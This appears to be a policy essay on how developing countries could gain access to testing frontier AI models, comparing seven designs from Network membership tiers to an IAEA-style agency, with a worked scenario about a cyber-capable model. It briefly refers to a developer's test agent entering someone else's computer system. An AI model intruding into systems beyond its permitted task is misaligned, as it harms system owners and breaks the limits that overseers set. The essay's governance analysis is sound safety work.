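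In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) worry that small countries could build shared resources in good faith and end up supplying AI companies with training material. Training on public tests would also make them less reliable, since models can memorise the answers. An institute could avoid this by publishing only some of its questions.

### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

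This group consists of research and civil society organisations in Asia, Africa and Latin America and, despite its name, has no formal link to the Network of government institutes. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab, which Urvashi Aneja runs, ITS Rio in Brazil, the Global Center on AI Governance and the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras, an Indian engineering university.

Aneja said at the launch on 20 February that many developing countries were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Local organisations could meanwhile find problems that laboratory tests miss. In Digital Watch's transcript of the launch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gives an example from Malawi, where the local phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A health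 assistant trained in English could miss an emergency.

The group announced five projects for its first year: building benchmarks in several languages, classifying harms related to gender, advising governments on buying AI, improving evaluation methods, and checking whether language models are useful to doctors. Abhishek Singh promised support from India's AI mission but did not name a sum.

In May the group announced a *Global South AI Safety Report* on how people in these countries build and use AI and what goes wrong. It hopes to publish the first edition before the Swiss AI summit of 2027, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026). The group also asked the UN Dialogue to support independent evaluators instead of relying on what companies report about themselves. These are plans and proposals, so it is too early to judge the group by its findings.

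Kenya's envoy, Philip Thigo, raised the question of access at the launch. He said that many of his colleagues who evaluated models did so "from an external point of view" and lacked computing power and red-teaming experience. By then, Kenya had been in the government Network for over a year.

At the summit, thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, signed voluntary commitments to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. They did not promise to let outsiders do the testing, but a group with a good Hausa or Telugu test could still offer it to them as a way to meet the commitments.

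### Associate and observer places in the Network

The simplest reform would be for the Network to publish rules for joining, with three levels of membership. Observers could attend technical meetings and read drafts. Associates could also contribute tasks to joint tests, and full members could take part in decisions. To become an associate, a government might have to name a responsible office, appoint a technical contact and contribute to one joint exercise a year. Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks to the 2025 exercise, which suggests that a small country could manage this.

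Members would share methods and the results of joint tests, and nobody would need to handle an unreleased model. Each government would pay for its own staff and travel. Existing members could refuse an applicant but would have to say which criterion it had failed.

That last point could make the reform hard to agree on. China would meet most technical criteria, so the members would have to admit it or write down the political rule that keeps it out. They could require every member's consent to admit a candidate, which would openly acknowledge that the decision is political but would let the United States block India. They could also admit countries to particular working groups, so that China might join work on multilingual tests without taking part in discussions of cyberattacks.

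A larger Network would also reach decisions more slowly, and observers might travel a long way to meetings where they have no say in the decisions. Letting associates vote on the exercises they contribute to would give them some influence without requiring all members to agree on everything.

### Graded sharing of methods, results and sensitive findings

The British and American institutes could also share more of what they know. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding what to give the rest of the Network. An institute first asks whether sharing a piece of information would build trust, skills or agreement among the members. It then asks whether the information belongs to a company, and whether a leak would help someone misuse a model or build a more powerful one. If either of the last two answers is yes, the institute keeps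 the information from the Network, though it might still give it to a close ally. If the answer is unclear, it decides case by case.

This produces three grades:

- **Share by default:** evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute.
- **Decide case by case:** detailed test methods, forecasts of what models will be able to do, and test results once the model is on sale.
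- **Withhold from the Network:** test results before release, access to unreleased models, company secrets, and reports of break-ins at developers.

The institute running the test would handle the model, pay for the work and decide what to release. The developer could object, and an institute that relied on voluntary agreements would usually have to heed the objection.

Thurnherr's most restrictive grade includes warnings before release, which an excluded government would find most useful. The reasons are partly commercial, since a rival company could learn from a leaked result what a new model can do, and the developer might then stop cooperating.

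But a result can range from one sentence to a full set of prompts and transcripts. Thurnherr accepts that the level of detail matters and wants later work to divide the categories more finely. An obvious division would separate scores and methods from a short warning that a model able to attack poorly defended networks will soon be on sale. The warning need not name the developer, and most of what a rival could learn from it would appear in the developer's own announcement a few weeks later.

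Sharing could also make the institutes' tests too alike, a problem Thurnherr calls a research "monoculture". Members could reduce this by sharing their measurement methods while each institute still writes some of its own questions.

### Security assurances in return for access

The remaining ways to examine an unreleased model require the developer to trust somebody new. The white paper *Voice and Access in AI* argues that countries without frontier models should get more access to AI, and more say in governing it, through arrangements that also address the security and commercial concerns of the states that have them. It proposes aligning the two sides' interests, designing institutions in which more countries take part, and giving assurances about safety.

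In such a trade for testing, a Kenyan institute might let outside inspectors check its computers, have its staff vetted, accept a record of every query and agree not to use the model for attacks. In return, the developer would promise a stated level of access for a stated period. The developer could begin with a few supervised queries and allow more access after each test without a breach.

The security terms should match the access the institute receives. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no AI company had yet reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level should stop most criminal gangs and dishonest insiders, but not a leading intelligence service. Developers could reasonably demand strong protection from anyone who held the weights, but it would be odd to demand more of a tester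 who only sent queries than the companies had achieved for the weights themselves.

Developers would also have to make promises to the governments testing their models. Kenya could spend two years securing a laboratory and then lose access overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026. A fair agreement would therefore include notice of any suspension, reasons for it and a date for review. Although a developer could not promise to disobey an American order, it could promise to treat all its foreign testers alike once the order ended.

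### Visiting staff and supervised remote testing

A developer that does not want to give another laboratory access to its models could let a foreign engineer join the testing at a laboratory that already has access. For example, a Nigerian engineer might spend a year at the British institute, working alongside its staff, on its machines and under its rules. The engineer would help choose tests and see the results, but would take home only information that the institute and the developer had approved. Nigeria could pay the engineer's salary and Britain the other costs.

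One precedent is the 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes, which Belfield notes included plans to explore staff exchanges. An exchange with Nigeria would be less equal because Nigeria has no comparable institute to host staff in return, but a Nigerian visitor could bring languages and local knowledge that the hosts lack.

In the remote version, testers in Lagos would send their queries through the British institute's system, and the institute could stop a session at any time. A more cautious host could ask the testers for a sealed set of questions, run them itself and return the scores. The testers would still choose the questions but would have no contact with the model. A developer would probably find this last arrangement the easiest to accept.

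Britain, the developer and, in practice, Washington could each refuse a staff exchange. A government that relied on staff it sent to London would also risk losing them, because an engineer who did well there might stay. A contract could require the engineer to return, but a good job at home would probably work better. That is one reason to pair exchanges with a laboratory at home, even one that tests only released models.

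### Regional institutes

A regional institute would pool the staff and money of several governments. Segun and colleagues have proposed one for Africa, as has Orembo. A South-East Asian institute could build on Singapore's, which already belongs to the Network and has led joint tests in several of the region's languages.

Only the institute's own staff would handle a model. They would give the developer full findings and send member governments a summary, with more detail for a government whose systems were at particular risk. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put an average institute's budget at $10 million. If 20 governments split that equally, each would pay $500,000, though richer members could pay more. A developer would negotiate one agreement and check one site instead of 20, which would also greatly reduce the risk of a leak.

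Governments already accept this kind of arrangement in the Network, where the European Commission's AI Office represents Germany and Italy. But the Commission has its own legal powers and budget, and an African or South-East Asian institute would need its members to grant it both.

An Atlantic Council analysis supports a federation of institutes that share methods but keep their own priorities, much as the internet uses common standards without a central authority. Thigo asked the Global South Network for regional branches, and Aneja said the network planned to have them. Those branches could provide language tests and local evidence, but they could not sign a testing agreement for a government.

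Members of a regional institute would disagree about what to test. Kenya might want tests involving mobile money, while Senegal might want tests in Wolof, and the host country would probably have more influence than either. A written formula for dividing the institute's time could help. For example, the institute might spend half its time on risks that all members share and the rest on each member's priorities in turn.

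Some members would also trust each other less than they trust Britain. A government at odds with its neighbour would not want that neighbour to learn which of its networks were weak. The staff could keep such findings from other members and publish only the general lessons, as auditors do when they have several clients in the same industry.

### A duty to notify affected states

Under this design, a developer that discovered its test agent had entered someone else's system would have to tell the owner and the national cyber agency by a fixed deadline. The first notice could be short, giving the time, the system and what the agent appeared to have done, and a fuller report would follow. The developer would cover the costs, and the state receiving the notice would never handle the model.

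The same duty should apply to governments that test, since the British institute had an accident of this kind too.

Developers may object that they often learn of an intrusion months later and cannot immediately tell whose system it was. The deadline could start when the developer identifies the owner, if the law also requires developers to keep and search records. Otherwise a company could avoid the duty by not looking. Early notices would sometimes be wrong, but a victim could more easily correct a mistaken warning than recover from an intrusion it had never heard about.

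If the law of a victim's country could not reach the developer, the United States could impose the duty on American companies. A voluntary agreement could come sooner if the institutes first decided what counts as an incident. Thurnherr includes incident definitions among the things the institutes could safely share by default.

### Testing as a condition of sale

A country could refuse to let a developer sell a frontier model until an approved tester had examined it. Belfield calls one version of this a "release gate". The developer gives the regulator its own test results, independent testers examine the model, and the regulator decides whether to allow the release or ask for more safeguards. A Brazilian law might require the developer to pay a fee to cover the work.

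Such a law could give Brazil pre-deployment testing only if the developer waited for Brazilian approval before releasing the model anywhere. A developer would more likely release it in the United States first and sell it in Brazil later. Brazilians would still have some protection from the model's faults when their own hospitals and banks used it, but attackers abroad could already be using it against them. The law also would not cover open-weight models that Brazilians downloaded from foreign sites.

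Amir Banifatemi, who leads responsible AI at the technology company Cognizant, gave the best argument for compulsion at the Global South Network's launch. "There is no penalty of not being safe," he said, so companies do not budget enough for safety. A refusal to buy would give them a reason to budget more.

A developer might leave a small market rather than submit a model for testing, and the government would then learn nothing about the model. A country could lower that risk by starting with public contracts, as Rumman Chowdhury proposed in Geneva. Aneja also sees public purchasing as a way for developing countries to influence the market. A regulator could save time by accepting a British certificate for cyber and biological dangers and adding its own tests of local languages and uses.

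Trade agreements could limit what officials can demand. Chandrasekhar and Ávila write that recent American agreements with India and Indonesia include stricter protection of trade secrets. A law that allowed testers to send queries would be easier to defend than one that required a company to hand over its code or weights.

### An international agency

The most ambitious design is an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In Belfield's version, it would write common safety standards, check that countries and companies followed them, and help member states share AI's benefits. Sharing benefits matters most to countries without frontier developers, because they would otherwise be joining an organisation that mainly inspected laboratories in other countries.

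Belfield would build the agency in stages. National institutes would first test models and compare their methods. Governments would turn the best methods into standards at the AI summits, then check whether developers had published what they promised. Inspectors would visit data centres only later, and perhaps run evaluations there. Agency staff would handle the model on the developer's premises and report to the member states, which would pay for the work.

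Critics say that governments do not agree on the danger, that software is harder to inspect than uranium, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield answers that testing can provide the missing evidence about the danger, that training a frontier model takes large, visible data centres, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. About 92% of UN members belong to the IAEA.

The answer about data centres is only partly convincing. An inspector could establish that a company had trained a large model and still not know what the model could do. The agency would still have to test the model, so it would need the same access that governments now struggle to get.

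Belfield would give states a reason to join by allowing only countries with certified rules to import the most advanced AI chips. That could persuade a country with a large AI industry, but it might shut out Kenya because it lacks a regulator. The agency would have to help poorer members meet the standard before enforcing it. Belfield also discusses an alternative, based on the international civil aviation body, that would certify each country's rules and let national authorities inspect companies. It would be less intrusive, but Kenya would again depend on American or British officials to examine American models.

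The United States could block either version by not joining, and the White House has rejected treaty-based approaches to AI governance. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, but says governments can take the early steps separately. Common test methods would be useful even if nobody founded the agency.

### Comparing the seven designs

The ratings below are judgements, and the times assume that governments start in early 2027 and meet no unusual resistance.

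| Design | Security exposure | Cost | Speed | Voice gained | Dependence on developer or US consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the Network | Very low | Low: staff time and travel | Months after the members agree | Moderate for associates, low for observers | No developer consent; the US could block it if members decide by consensus |
| Graded sharing | Very low for warnings and standards, higher for detailed findings | Low | At once for methods, months for warnings | Low | High for results before release |
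| Visiting or remote testers | Low if the host supervises closely | Moderate | About a year, mainly for vetting | Moderate | High |
| Regional institute | Moderate: one new site to protect | High in total, moderate for each member | Two years or more | High within the region | None for released open-weight models, high for unreleased closed ones |
| Duty to notify | Very low | Low for governments; developers pay | One to two years for a law | Low | Low where the law can reach the developer |
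| Testing as a condition of sale | Low to moderate | Moderate; fees could cover it | Two years or more | High for the country's own market | Moderate: the developer can leave the market |
| International agency | Low to high, depending on inspectors' access | Very high | Many years | High if all members have a real vote | Very high |

A government could combine several of these arrangements, because each addresses different problems. For example, a duty to notify deals with harm that neither a place in the Network nor graded sharing would prevent.

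### A four-week test of a cyber-capable model

Suppose an American developer plans to release a model in 28 days. It gives the model to the British institute, which soon finds that the model can take over poorly defended company networks. Suppose also that an African institute in Nairobi represents 20 governments and has a few dozen staff.

Under Thurnherr's grades, Nairobi would already have the British testing software and standards. It would receive no results during the 28 days, because pre-release results are in the most restricted category. If the two institutes had agreed on a short warning system, Britain could tell Nairobi on day 14 that a model able to take over weakly defended networks would go on sale in about two weeks.

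Nairobi would pass the warning to the 20 national cyber agencies, which could disconnect unneeded old servers, install overdue updates and arrange extra staff around the release date. But nobody in Nairobi could ask whether the model's safeguards worked in Hausa, or whether it could break into the tax software that several members used.

Kenya's government could get answers to both questions if it had two engineers working in London. Vetting can take months, so the engineers would have to be in place before the developer offered the model. They could bring 200 dangerous requests in Hausa and matching ones in English. If a native speaker took three minutes to judge each Hausa answer, judging all 200 would take ten hours, which leaves time for a second reader to check the first reader's judgments. A simulated copy of the tax system would take much longer to build, so the government would need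 to send it in advance.

If the model gave dangerous help in 12 of the 200 Hausa cases and two of the English ones, a gap that large would seldom arise by chance. The developer could repair the safeguard before release and ask London to repeat the test. The engineers could tell Nairobi about the Hausa weakness and whether the repair had worked, but they would leave the successful prompts in London.

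If the Nairobi institute had its own agreement with the developer, it could run these tests itself from the first day. It might spend two weeks testing, a third week checking surprising results and the fourth discussing fixes. Its staff could follow up an odd answer in Swahili without asking London for time on the model. The 20 governments would receive a summary before release, and the developer would receive the prompts. But the institute would have to pay for secure premises and engineers before the 28 days began.

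If the White House asked the developer on day three to suspend foreign testing, testers in London would have to stop and could send only a warning based on three days' work. The visiting engineers and the Nairobi institute would also lose access. On release day, the Nairobi institute could buy ordinary access to the model and run its 200 Hausa requests that afternoon. It would have the first answers by evening, but no sooner than any other customer could get them.
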